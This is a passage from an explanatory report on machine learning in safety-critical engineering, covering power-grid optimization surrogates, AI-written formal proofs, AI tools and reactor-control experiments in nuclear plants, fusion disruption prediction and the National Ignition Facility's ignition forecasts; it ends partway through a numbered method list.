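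Suri and colleagues explain why an accurate prediction can be a poor starting point. The standard solvers use an interior-point method, which begins well inside all the limits and approaches them gradually. The optimal solution lies at some of the limits, where the method has no room to move. On a 118-bus grid, the solver took an average of 22.6 steps from its default starting point and 23.7 from the exact solution. The method also requires starting values for how strongly each limit affects the cost. When given the exact solution and all of these additional values, the solver took 3.3 steps. When a neural network predicted the full set of values, it took 5.4 steps, 76% fewer than from the default. Earlier studies had reported reductions of 30% to 46% from predicting the settings alone, but they had used a worse starting point than the solver's default for comparison.

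On the GridSFM benchmark, however, starting from the exact settings alone sped up the solver by a factor of 1.49 on the South Carolina grid. The two studies used different grids and solver options, and perhaps different default starting points, so the value of a warm start seems to depend heavily on such details.

Another option is to repair the surrogate's output. *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (2026) places a correction step between the surrogate and the grid. This step calculates the state that the predicted settings would produce and uses any violations to revise the settings. *UNION* (2026) describes a similar step that stops when the solution is feasible, when it can make no further progress, or when it runs out of iterations. In the last two cases, the operator does not get a usable answer.

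*A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) reports that every constraint held in its tests on grids with 118 and 9,241 buses. The method solves an optimization problem to find the feasible solution closest to the neural network's output. The network saves less time when this repair step requires more computation.

Operators could also use faster conventional software instead of a surrogate. In *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses*, Donnot, Tazi and colleagues (2026) of the French grid operator RTE tested this on a simpler problem called power flow, in which the generator settings are already known and the software only has to find the resulting voltages. They compared nine conventional solvers with three learned ones on 15 grids.

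The conventional solvers that run on ordinary processors differed in speed by a factor of roughly 300 to 1,000. A surrogate can therefore look very fast or rather slow depending on which solver its developers compare it with. The fastest learned model beat the best conventional solver running on one processor core, but not the same solver using the whole processor, which was 16 times faster on average. The RTE team's new solver for graphics processors also outperformed the learned models.

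The conventional solvers were also far more accurate. On a 118-bus grid, the best published learned model had an average error more than 1,000 times that of a standard solver, and its error was much larger when the grid was close to having no solution. The learned models were not retrained for the larger grids, so versions trained for those grids might do better.

Surrogates could save more time on optimal power flow because it takes much longer to solve, and these results do not settle whether they do. Donnot and colleagues mention another group's reports of real gains on this problem. Giraud and colleagues report speedups of up to 60,397 times, but these are relative to a single solver, and a faster one would reduce them. Faster power-flow software would also help surrogates, since the power network and many repair methods run a power-flow calculation for every prediction.

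### Can AI write the missing proofs?

Proofs about ordinary software have recently become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to OpenNET's news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026, in Russian).

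People can trust the result without reading all those lines. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, verified program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. A warm start is similarly safe because reliable software decides whether to accept the unreliable software's proposal.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program feeds data into a library. The proofs show that the program will not crash, misuse memory or fail one of its built-in checks for any input under 64 megabytes, within a model of one type of processor and operating system.

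The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. The project converted these tests into formal specifications, so Claude did not have to invent the requirement that the software never crash. That requirement is sensible for almost any program, but it is not enough for a grid surrogate. GridSFM's indexing bug produced wrong numbers without stopping the program, so a proof that the software never crashes would not have ruled it out.

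The voltage and line limits supply much of the missing specification, but engineers still have to choose the range of demand, the possible outages, the permitted file formats and the acceptable size of a power imbalance. If they leave something out, a correct proof can still fail to establish the property they need, as the 793-bus grid illustrates. Making proofs easier to write does not remove the need for these choices, although an AI system could help engineers notice an omission.

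Even with a complete specification, a neural network is harder to reason about than a software library. Programmers divide code into parts with understandable jobs, and a proof can follow that structure. For example, it might show that a loop never reads past the end of a list, then use this fact wherever the loop appears. A network's individual weights have no such jobs, and whether a flow stays below its limit can depend on thousands of them together. A language model can save people the labor of writing out the cases of a proof, but that does not help much if there are 2⁷⁵⁰ of them. Someone, or some AI system, would have to find tighter bounds or a better way to divide the problem, which would be a mathematical advance and not just a saving in labor. This is possible, since AI has recently solved mathematical problems that looked harder.

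Sometimes no proof exists because the network does break a limit for some input. When Claude found bugs in the libraries, it could write a fix and then prove the corrected code safe. A network has no faulty line to correct, so its developers would have to retrain it, which can change its answers for any other input, and then start the verification again.

AI-written proofs may be more useful for the conventional software around a surrogate. A program that calculates the grid state that a set of generator settings would produce and checks it against every limit is ordinary code with an exact specification. If Claude or a similar system proved that program correct, the program could reject every proposal that breaks a limit in the grid model, even if the surrogate remained unverified. The operator would still need an accurate grid model and a conventional solver fast enough to supply replacement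 settings whenever the program rejects a proposal.

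## Machine learning in nuclear power plants

A nuclear power plant already has the kind of independent check that a grid surrogate needs. Its control system moves control rods, which absorb neutrons, to keep the reactor at the desired power. A separate protection system monitors quantities such as temperature and pressure and shuts the reactor down, which engineers call a trip, if any crosses a fixed limit. In principle, an operator could let a machine learning model influence the control system and rely on the protection system to catch its mistakes.

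The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US (the CNSC, ONR and NRC) classify AI by how much harm a failure could do and how much the system decides without a person. Their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), treats failures of AI that helps design or maintain a safety system as potentially serious because people could overlook an error, even though they have time to check the output. AI that controls or protects a reactor may leave no time for checking, so either it has to work or something more robust has to make up for its failure.

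Plants and laboratories are using or testing machine learning to search documents, prepare license applications, plan maintenance, detect faults, and control a reactor.

### Document search and license applications

Diablo Canyon in California was the first US nuclear plant to use generative AI, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. Its operator, PG&E, uses Neutron Enterprise, a document search tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon. PG&E vice president Maureen Zawalick estimates that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year on searches (The Markup, *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear*, 2025). She calls the tool a "copilot", not a "decision-maker". Collecting the required documents for one valve repair would normally take about 180 days, and Zawalick told Business Insider (2026) that a team of the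 same size could do it in 40 with Neutron. These figures are the operator's estimates of time and don't show whether the tool finds every relevant record.

Such tools spread quickly in 2026. In August, Atomic Canyon and three industry organizations offered US plants the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum's finding that AI tools were offered that year for nearly all 94 US reactors and accepted for most of them.

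A search tool can still contribute to an accident, as in Pan and colleagues' example of the outdated repair procedure. When Robert Austin of the Electric Power Research Institute presented NIVA to the NRC in March 2026, his slides included a warning that every screenshot showed unverified output (Austin, 2026, in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*). According to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*, Atomic Canyon itself considers existing AI benchmarks insufficient for nuclear work and is developing new ones with Idaho National Laboratory.

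A newer use of AI is drafting license applications. *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports that the US now allows at most 18 months for licensing a commercial reactor design, so developers want to write their applications faster. In April 2026 the Department of Energy announced that a tool from the company Everstar had generated one chapter of an application as a proof of concept. The American Nuclear Society's *Tech giants and nuclear leaders make news at CERAWeek* relays Microsoft's statements that its AI shortened the permitting process of the reactor developer Aalo Atomics by 92% and that Idaho National Laboratory uses AI to draft engineering and safety analysis reports. Microsoft sells the software, and the 92% figure does not measure how many errors reviewers found.

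### Maintenance and fault detection

Most proposed uses of AI inside plants were still pilots in September 2025, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's report *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*. One exception is a model that predicts moisture carryover in boiling water reactors, which send steam from the core directly to the turbine. Water droplets carried in the steam can damage turbine parts and increase workers' exposure to radiation. Engineers use the model's predictions to plan how to load new fuel and schedule operations. The model's developers built physical constraints into it and warn that nuclear datasets tend to be small.

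Southern Nuclear, which runs several US reactors, uses AI agents to help staff review plant performance and assess the risks of maintenance work (Burkett, 2025, in *AI at work*). Argonne National Laboratory is developing a tool to detect plant faults early, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *ANL studies AI's role in nuclear safety*.

Maintenance software can affect reactor safety even if it has no connection to the reactor's controls. The three regulators imagine an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip may force the reactor to trip too. As a result, the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended.

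### Control experiments

Researchers have gone further on PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* described an experiment that linked the reactor with supercomputers in Idaho and a Microsoft data center in Virginia. The team first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with an automatic feedback loop, then added a reinforcement learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system sent instructions to move an auxiliary control rod and kept the power steady without anyone at the site moving a rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems could override it throughout.

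Idaho's announcement omits the hours of operation and the number of adjustments, so the experiment shows that remote learned control is possible but not how often it would fail.

A related Purdue project uses several models in sequence. Chatzidakis (2026) describes the steps:

1. One model identifies the reactor's state, such as startup or constant power, and others look for abnormal sensor readings.
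2. Fixed rules limit which control actions the system may consider.
3. A neural network forecasts what each remaining action would do.
4. A scoring system rejects any action that exceeds the safety constraints and picks the best of the rest.

The fixed rules in step 2 work even if every learned model is wrong. The check in step 4 depends on the forecast, so a bad forecast could let a dangerous action through.

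Another project, Prometheus, has shown that AI can control a simulated small reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International. There is no sign that commercial plants let AI control their reactors. Oak Ridge's *Status report on regulatory criteria* found that plants were using AI only for purposes unrelated to safety. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to keep making operating decisions for a very long time, according to the Chinese news report *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (IT之家, 2026).

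### What nuclear safety practice asks of software

Engineers who write software for a reactor's safety systems follow standards such as IEEE 7-4.3.2 and IEC 60880. The three regulators consider these standards a starting point for AI, although they were not written with AI in mind. A trained neural network meets some of their requirements but not others.

Neural networks fail most clearly on traceability. Reviewers expect to follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. If the requirement is to trip when pressure exceeds 16 megapascals, they can find the comparison in the code and test it just above and just below 16. They can also ask what any given line of code is for, but a neural network has no such lines to inspect. The IAEA notes that engineers can validate such a model only by its performance and other indirect methods, which may rule it out where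 a plant needs formal verification. Operators also lose a way to catch faults. The three regulators point out that reactor operators can memorize conventional logic circuits and readily notice when one misbehaves.

A protection system must respond within a fixed time, even in the worst case. An ordinary neural network of fixed size performs the same calculations for every input, so engineers can bound its running time more easily than that of a program with complicated loops. A language model that writes replies of varying length lacks this advantage, as does a control loop that depends on a distant data center.

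Independence means that a fault in one safety layer must not disable another. Plants achieve it with separate sensors, power supplies, cables and rooms. Whether a neural network meets this requirement depends on how engineers connect it, not on how they train it. But a neural network often predicts better with data from all over the plant, which gives designers a reason to connect systems they would otherwise keep separate.

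Engineers must also guard against common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several layers or copies at once. A typical protection system has four channels and shuts down the reactor when at least two of them send a trip signal. Suppose each channel misses one dangerous event in 100. The system fails if three or more channels miss the same event, which happens only about four times in a million if the misses are independent. But if all four channels run the same network on nearly identical readings, they will miss the same events, and the system will fail about once in 100.

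Identical copies of a conventional program share the same weaknesses, so engineers add a backup of a different design. A second neural network trained on the same data as the first would not be different enough to serve as that backup. A flaw in a model that many reactors share could also affect all of them.

### How many tests without a failure are enough

If engineers cannot inspect a network's reasoning, they can still test it many times. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is

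(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

This probability falls to 5% when *np* = −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of *n* straight successes would be below 5%. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The same rule gave the limit of one serious harm in 1,600 patients for the medical assistant in Kenya.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
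|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

A trial of a protection system is an event in which the system should trip the reactor. If each of the 94 US reactors had one such event a year, collecting 30,000 of them would take about 320 years. A controller works continuously, so engineers count hours instead. One reactor accumulates 30,000 hours in less than three and a half years, but the resulting bound of one failure per 10,000 hours still allows nearly one failure a year.

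The trials must also be representative, with each kind of event included as often as it occurs in real operation. Testing a system on thirty thousand small pressure changes provides very little evidence of how it would handle a broken coolant pipe. Engineers can add simulated pipe breaks, but to combine the results into one failure rate they need to know how often pipes break in real plants, and breaks are too rare for that frequency to be measured well.

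The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They also consider that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of most AI systems' safety. After *n* trials without a failure, the 3/*n* rule gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*n* on the failure probability of any device, however complicated, but only if the trials are independent and representative. Nobody knows how to show that they are for a network with many inputs. It might be possible for a small network with a few well-understood inputs, so the regulators' first statement may be too strong in that case.

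### Retraining and simulated trials

Successful trials are evidence only for the version of the network that was tested. Retraining can change any of the network's outputs, so the old version's 30,000 successes do not bound the new version's failure rate. An engineer who changes one routine in a conventional program can often show that the others still work as before, and so keep most of the evidence.

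Plants cannot simply avoid retraining, because equipment wears, technicians replace sensors, and each new load of fuel behaves a little differently. If a network is never retrained, its inputs will gradually drift away from its training data, a problem known as distribution shift. But if a plant refuels every 18 months and retrains its controller each time, even a controller that never fails will accumulate only about 13,000 hours of operation before retraining restarts the count. That is only enough to show that it fails less than about twice a year.

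Engineers can recover some evidence by running the new version on recorded events. This works for a network that only decides whether to trip the reactor, as long as nobody used the recordings to retrain it or to choose between versions. It works less well for a controller, because a controller's actions change what happens next, and the recordings show only what followed the old version's actions.

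A simulator can quickly run 30,000 trials of a neural network, including accidents that nobody would cause on purpose. But these trials are evidence about the real plant only to the extent that the simulator matches it. The network's real failure rate can be as high as its simulated failure rate plus the share of real events in which a simulator error hides a failure. If that share is one in 1,000, even a billion simulated trials without a failure cannot show that the network fails in fewer than one in 1,000 real events.

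*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes such a mismatch in a robotic arm for capturing space debris. Some of the arm's requirements appeared to hold in simulation, but tests on a physical arm revealed gaps. Small programs that checked the requirements while the arm ran detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced.

PUR-1 is valuable partly because researchers can compare the reactor with its digital twin, a simulation that receives live data from it. In an earlier study, an algorithm tested this way predicted changes in a measure of power stability with 99% accuracy, according to Modern Power Systems' *The first nuke experiments of their kind in the USA*. The reactor can supply plenty of normal data but none from severe accidents, which makes it hard to validate a simulator for them. Chatzidakis notes that a shortage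 of abnormal data can also limit how well a model detects cyberattacks.

### What the regulators have done

The joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US regulators sets no requirements but indicates what they would expect. They want designers to choose the simplest technology that does the job, use several independent layers of defense, and understand how the AI could fail. They also want applicants to weigh AI's benefits against its risks. For example, a robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box could spare workers a radiation dose, which might outweigh a small risk that it damages the box. They expect AI to be very hard to justify where a failure would have very severe consequences.

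In June 2023, the US regulator, the NRC, also began reviewing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides for gaps. According to the NRC, the resulting report, published in October 2024, concluded that the framework is generally sufficient for AI. But the Southwest Research Institute, which prepared the analysis, found potential gaps in 71 guides. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists eight kinds of gaps. For example, some guides assume that a person will carry out an action, and some testing programs might leave out AI. Existing standards from professional societies do not readily fill these gaps.

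The two findings are compatible because a rule can require safety systems to be reliable, whether they use neural networks or relays, without specifying what evidence would be enough. Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist, made a similar point in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), describing the regulations as fairly flexible but verifying explainability as "more nuanced".

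The institute recommended new guidance on data quality, tests that cover rare events, fail-safe design, and testing the calculations AI performs. In September 2025, an NRC working group favored new guidance documents over both new regulations and no change. It acknowledged that without guidance, neither applicants nor reviewers can easily tell whether an application is complete.

The agency published an AI strategic plan that same month and held a public workshop in September 2026, according to the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence*. The agency now calls the technology "super intelligence", following an executive order, but the new name does not change what an applicant must prove. The NRC is also working with French and German organizations on software that classifies reports of events at nuclear plants. Experts can check these classifications without time pressure, so the project will probably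 reveal little about the evidence needed for a controller.

### Can a simple protection system make an unproven controller safe?

Some engineers would argue that nobody needs to prove the controller reliable if a simple, well-tested protection system shuts the reactor down whenever a limit is crossed, because the controller can then be wrong without causing an accident. PUR-1 worked this way, and Chris Ritter of Idaho National Laboratory credited the safety case with making the experiment possible. The three regulators accept the principle and suggest that conventional systems could limit an AI system's outputs to a safe range, so that trust depends on the whole design instead of the AI.

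This greatly reduces the evidence needed. The frequency of accidents is roughly

accidents per year = demands on the protection system per year × probability that it fails on demand

Suppose the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. If a learned controller adds no more than one demand a year, it adds at most one accident in 10,000 years. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers could show that the controller stays within one demand a year from three years of operation in which it causes none, without needing 30,000 dangerous events.

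The first limit of this argument follows from the same formula. A controller that causes ten demands a year results in ten times the accident rate of one that causes a single demand, even with the same protection system. Engineers therefore still have to measure how often a controller pushes the reactor toward its limits.

The multiplication also assumes that the controller's errors and the protection system's failures are independent. If both rely on the same temperature sensor and it reads too low, the controller may raise the power while the protection system fails to detect the problem. Purdue's tests included an attack that adds a small bias to a sensor's readings. A protection system with its own sensors would still work during such an attack, unless the attacker could reach those sensors too.

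Shutting down must also be safe, as it nearly always is at PUR-1 because the reactor produces so little heat. Just after a large power reactor trips, its fuel still produces about 6% of its full-power heat and needs cooling for a long time. If a learned system also managed the cooling pumps, inserting the control rods would not be enough to correct its mistakes.

A controller can damage a plant without exceeding any set limit. For example, it could change the power so often that repeated heating and cooling weakens metal parts, even though every temperature stays within its permitted range. Engineers could also limit how fast or how often the power changes, but only if they had thought of the problem.

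The argument fails when AI replaces the protection system, because no simpler system then backs up the AI unless engineers add one. It can also fail when AI helps write the safety analysis that engineers use to set the protection system's limits. If an error by the drafting tool makes a limit too high, the protection system will trip too late. The remaining safeguard is a person who checks the analysis, and the three regulators warn that people may stop checking a system that is usually right. A drafting tool that never touches the controls could therefore need stricter checking than an AI that moves a control rod but is backed up by an independent protection system.

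## Fusion experiments: prediction from few measurements

The most common kind of fusion experiment is the tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma that carries a large electric current. A plasma is a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. Sometimes the plasma breaks free of the magnetic fields and the current collapses, which physicists call a disruption. A fission plant's protection system can stop the reactor when something goes wrong, but a sudden stop in a tokamak can itself be an accident. Physicists would like to predict disruptions from past examples, but the large machines that most need protection can't safely produce many.

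Data are scarce for a different reason at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California. The laboratory can run only about ten full-scale fusion experiments a year, although a failed experiment does no damage.

### What a disruption alarm has to do

In a disruption, the plasma current can fall from a few million amperes to zero in a fraction of a second, according to *Disruption Prediction in Fusion Devices through Feature Extraction and Logistic Regression* (2023). The collapse puts extreme forces on the machine's structure, and the escaping heat can damage its walls. Today's tokamaks usually survive this, and their operators often accept disruptions in order to explore the machine's limits. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, will hold far more energy, and at most 1% of its experiments can be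 allowed to end in a disruption.

Prediction software reads measurements such as the plasma's current, density and magnetic fluctuations every few milliseconds and computes the risk of a disruption. An alarm rule compares that risk with a threshold. The control system can respond to an alarm by injecting gas or frozen pellets, which spread the energy more evenly over the walls. This response, called mitigation, takes only tens of milliseconds. Avoiding the disruption, for example by lowering the current in a controlled way, takes much longer. Mitigation does not prevent the disruption, so it would not be enough on its own to keep ITER within its 1% limit.

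A disruption alarm must come early enough for the mitigation system to act. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026) counts an alarm as successful only if it comes at least 40 milliseconds before the disruption, a deadline based on ITER's mitigation system. Some disruptions allow ample warning because impurities build up in the plasma over hundreds of milliseconds, but those that follow a "locked mode", a magnetic disturbance that stops rotating with the plasma, may allow only tens of milliseconds.

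A lower alarm threshold catches more disruptions but also ends more healthy experiments. False alarms can cause some damage, according to Zhu, Rea and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks*, but missed disruptions do more harm. If a miss were 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the control system should act whenever the risk exceeded 1 in 21, or about 5%. That rule works only if the software's probabilities are calibrated, and a 5% risk estimate is hard to check on a machine that has rarely disrupted.

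### Alarms on familiar machines

Prediction is difficult even on a single machine. Koshizuka and Yaguchi compared seven predictors on data from three tokamaks: Alcator C-Mod and DIII-D in the US, and EAST in China. The databases contain 27,465 experiments, called discharges or shots, of which 6,727 ended in disruptions. They trained and tested each predictor on one machine at a time, and set its threshold so that about 1% of normal discharges in a separate calibration set would raise an alarm.

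The alarms were scored by F1, which combines the share of disruptions caught in time with the share of alarms that were useful. The best average scores were 0.31 on C-Mod, 0.38 on DIII-D and 0.78 on EAST. A score of 0.38 could mean, for example, that a predictor catches 38% of disruptions in time and 38% of its alarms are useful. The scoring is strict, since late and repeated alarms count as false, but these results are still far from what ITER needs.

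The scores also varied widely between training runs. When the researchers trained the best DIII-D predictor three times from different random starting points, its F1 was 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61. Its ability to rank dangerous discharges above safe ones varied much less, so the choice of threshold explains part of the variation in F1. The researchers had a tenth of the DIII-D discharges for setting the threshold, including about 740 normal ones. Because 1% of 740 is only about seven, a few unusual discharges can move the threshold a long way.

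Disruptions on C-Mod are hard to predict because molybdenum from its walls can enter the plasma and radiate the heat away within a few tens of milliseconds. When Zhu and colleagues clustered stretches of data by similarity, about 40% of the C-Mod data from just before disruptions was mixed in with normal data. Most of those cases were fast collapses of this kind, and they argue that any predictor using the same measurements would struggle with them. Data from more discharges would not help much if the sensors show no sign of a disruption until it is too late.

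Koshizuka and Yaguchi mention a much higher AUROC, about 0.97, for an earlier network on the same machine, C-Mod, but that network was trained and evaluated differently, so the figures aren't comparable. As with the sepsis models, a score is hard to interpret without knowing which predictions the evaluation counts.

### Training on one tokamak and predicting on another

A new tokamak starts with no data, so its operators would have to use a predictor trained on an older machine. In one of the earliest attempts to do this, a model was 90% accurate on the machine that supplied its training data but no more than 70% accurate on another. Zhu and colleagues credit Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2019) with the first evidence that deep learning could find patterns useful on more than one machine.

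Zhu and colleagues then tested how many examples are needed from the new machine. They treated EAST as the new tokamak and trained a network on only 20 EAST disruptions, thousands of normal EAST discharges, and more than a thousand discharges from DIII-D and C-Mod. Its AUROC on EAST, measured 50 milliseconds before the disruption, was 0.959, compared with 0.973 for a network trained on EAST's full data. Data from the other two machines therefore made up for nearly all the missing EAST disruptions. Adding disruptions from other machines also improved predictions when DIII-D or C-Mod was treated as the new device. Disruptions had features in common across the machines, while normal operation was specific to each one.

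*Transferable Cross-Tokamak Disruption Prediction with Deep Hybrid Neural Network Feature Extractor* (2022) reports a similar recovery with even less data. Its network learned to extract warning signs of disruptions from data on J-TEXT, a smaller Chinese tokamak. It then needed only 20 discharges from EAST to perform about as well as a model trained on 1,896.

These results are encouraging, but if ITER kept to its limit of disruptions in 1% of discharges, collecting 20 examples would take 2,000 discharges. The examples in these studies also came from a machine that had run for years. A new tokamak would start at low power, and its first 20 disruptions might not resemble those at full power. Some researchers are trying to use this gradual start by learning how low-power discharges relate to high-power ones on the same machine.

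Another option is to look for any abnormal signal rather than known kinds of disruption. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar signals worse than familiar ones, so a large error can trigger an alarm. The paper trains the autoencoder on data from an existing machine and applies it to 350 EAST discharges in sequence, as if EAST had just been switched on. Starting with the first discharge, the network distinguished many dangerous periods from normal ones. But someone still has to choose how large an error counts as abnormal, and the 350 discharges were a random selection from a mature machine, not the first 350 from a new one.

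### Making machines look alike

Researchers can reduce the distribution shift between tokamaks in three main ways. They can express the measurements in a form that means the same thing on every machine, build in assumptions about the physics, or adapt the data and the network statistically.

The Greenwald fraction is an example of a dimensionless input, a ratio with no units. It divides the plasma's density by the density at which disruptions typically become likely:

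Greenwald fraction = *n*π*a*² ÷ *I*

Here *n* is the density in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, *a* is the radius of the plasma's cross-section in metres, and *I* is the current in millions of amperes. EAST typically runs at 0.45 million amperes with a radius of 0.45 metres, and J-TEXT at 0.2 million amperes with a radius of 0.25 metres. A density of 0.7 gives a fraction of 0.99 on EAST, almost at the limit, but only 0.69 on J-TEXT. A network that receives the fraction instead of the raw density does not have to learn this difference from examples.

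Few measurements convert easily from one machine to another. Zhu and colleagues note that both the chain of events before a disruption and the quantities that best reveal it differ between machines, so a common physical scale is hard to find and may not extend to ITER. They got the best results by rescaling each signal by its own machine's average and spread. This requires a lot of data from the new machine, but the data can all come from normal discharges.

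Physical assumptions can fail too. *Cross-tokamak Disruption Prediction based on Physics-Guided Feature Extraction and domain adaptation* (2023) builds known warning signs into its inputs and aligns data from different machines. The method assumes that disruptions have the same mechanism everywhere, which is only partly true. In Zhu's DIII-D data, most disruptive discharges had a locked mode as their last warning sign, whereas C-Mod had fast radiative collapses. *Time Series Viewmakers for Robust Disruption Prediction* (2024) used C-Mod as the "new machine" in its tests because many disruptive C-Mod discharges formed a group separate from those of DIII-D and EAST. ITER may add further mechanisms because fusion reactions will heat its plasma, which hardly happens in existing tokamaks.

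### A test without examples from the new machine

In *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to predict disruptions in a new machine without using examples of disruptions from that machine. They trained a network on 2,093 discharges from EAST and tested it on 1,596 from J-TEXT, of which 296 were disruptive.

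They tried to improve the transfer in two ways. They pretrained the network on more than 18 million short segments of EAST data. It learned to match magnetic signals with the X-ray and other measurements from the same moment, which needs no labels. They also simulated J-TEXT, using the physics code NIMROD to compute how the plasma would evolve and a second program to calculate what the sensors would record.

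The simulated signals were too clean, so Liu and colleagues split each one into its component frequencies, replaced the strength of each frequency with the average from real EAST disruptions, and kept the timing of the oscillations. Finally, they made the network's internal patterns for simulated and real data statistically similar.

The last column of the table is the average of the share of disruptions caught and the share of normal discharges without a false alarm. Guessing would give 50%.

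| Training | Tested on | Disruptions caught | Normal discharges with a false alarm | Accuracy | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAST data | EAST | 91% | 10% | 91% | 91% |
| EAST data | J-TEXT | 99% | 91% | 26% | 54% |
| With pretraining | J-TEXT | 79% | 56% | 50% | 62% |
| With pretraining and raw simulated signals | J-TEXT | 92% | 73% | 39% | 60% |
| With pretraining and adapted simulated signals | J-TEXT | 69% | 45% | 57% | 62% |

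On its own, the EAST network raised an alarm on almost every J-TEXT discharge. Pretraining clearly helped, but the value of the simulations is much less clear. Liu and colleagues emphasize the rise in accuracy from 50% to 57% with the adapted signals, but the network also caught fewer disruptions, and the average of the two rates hardly changed. A higher alarm threshold might have had much the same effect, and software that never raised an alarm would have been 81% accurate.

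The simulations may have added so little for several reasons. They take a lot of computing, so Liu and colleagues had only a few, and they made 12 training examples from each by reading it at different angles around the ring. The simulations covered only disruptions caused by injected impurities. Replacing the strength of every frequency with an EAST average may also have erased a warning sign, since a growing oscillation can be a sign that a plasma is becoming unstable.

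The study may have used some data from the new machine, J-TEXT, because Liu and colleagues describe the final alignment step as using features from the "target experimental domain". If these features came from real J-TEXT measurements, even unlabelled ones, ITER could not supply the equivalent before its first plasma. For now, a few real disruptions from the new machine seem much more useful than simulated ones.

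### Why ignition was hard to predict

At NIF, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a small capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. If the fuel gets hot and dense enough, fusion reactions heat it further and spread. NIF's scientists count a shot as ignition when the fusion energy exceeds the laser energy that reached the target. This definition leaves out most of the energy used to fire the laser, whose capacitors store 300 to 400 megajoules (MJ) to produce about 2 MJ of laser light (Hurricane, 2024).

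Simulations had a poor record of predicting ignition. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) cites an early prediction that about 1 MJ of laser energy would be enough. NIF used much more energy than that, but *Analysis of NIF scaling using physics informed machine learning* reports that none of more than 120 experiments with frozen fuel over eight years ignited. According to Hurricane, it proved harder than expected to keep the implosion stable and symmetrical, compress the fuel strongly, and cope with small flaws in the target and laser pulse.

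A simulation of a 2012 shot with a perfectly symmetrical capsule produced about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ neutrons, a measure of how much fusion took place. A three-dimensional simulation that included the known flaws, such as surface roughness and the thin membrane that holds the capsule, lowered this about 50-fold to 6.0 × 10¹⁴, close to the 4.2 × 10¹⁴ that the real shot produced. But physicists ran this simulation after the experiment, when they knew which flaws to include. Humbird, Gaffney and Kur explain in *Predicting performance variability of National Ignition Facility experiments* that a real forecast requires knowing the flaws in advance.

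### From a few past shots to a probability

LLNL's Cognitive Simulation team got around this by forecasting a distribution of flaws instead of the exact flaws of the next shot. In August 2021, a shot with 1.9 MJ of laser energy released 1.35 MJ, close to ignition. The laboratory then repeated the design several times. The fusion results were disappointing, but they varied greatly and so gave the team useful data on how much shots of the same design can differ.

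*Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) and *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations* (Kruse, Kur and colleagues) describe the method, which has six steps.

1. **Simulate the old design.** The team ran about 30,000 simulations of the 2021 capsule with different values for eight inputs. These covered the timing, power and length of the X-ray pulse, the amount of high-energy X-rays, three kinds of lopsidedness, and mix, the contamination of the fuel by capsule material.
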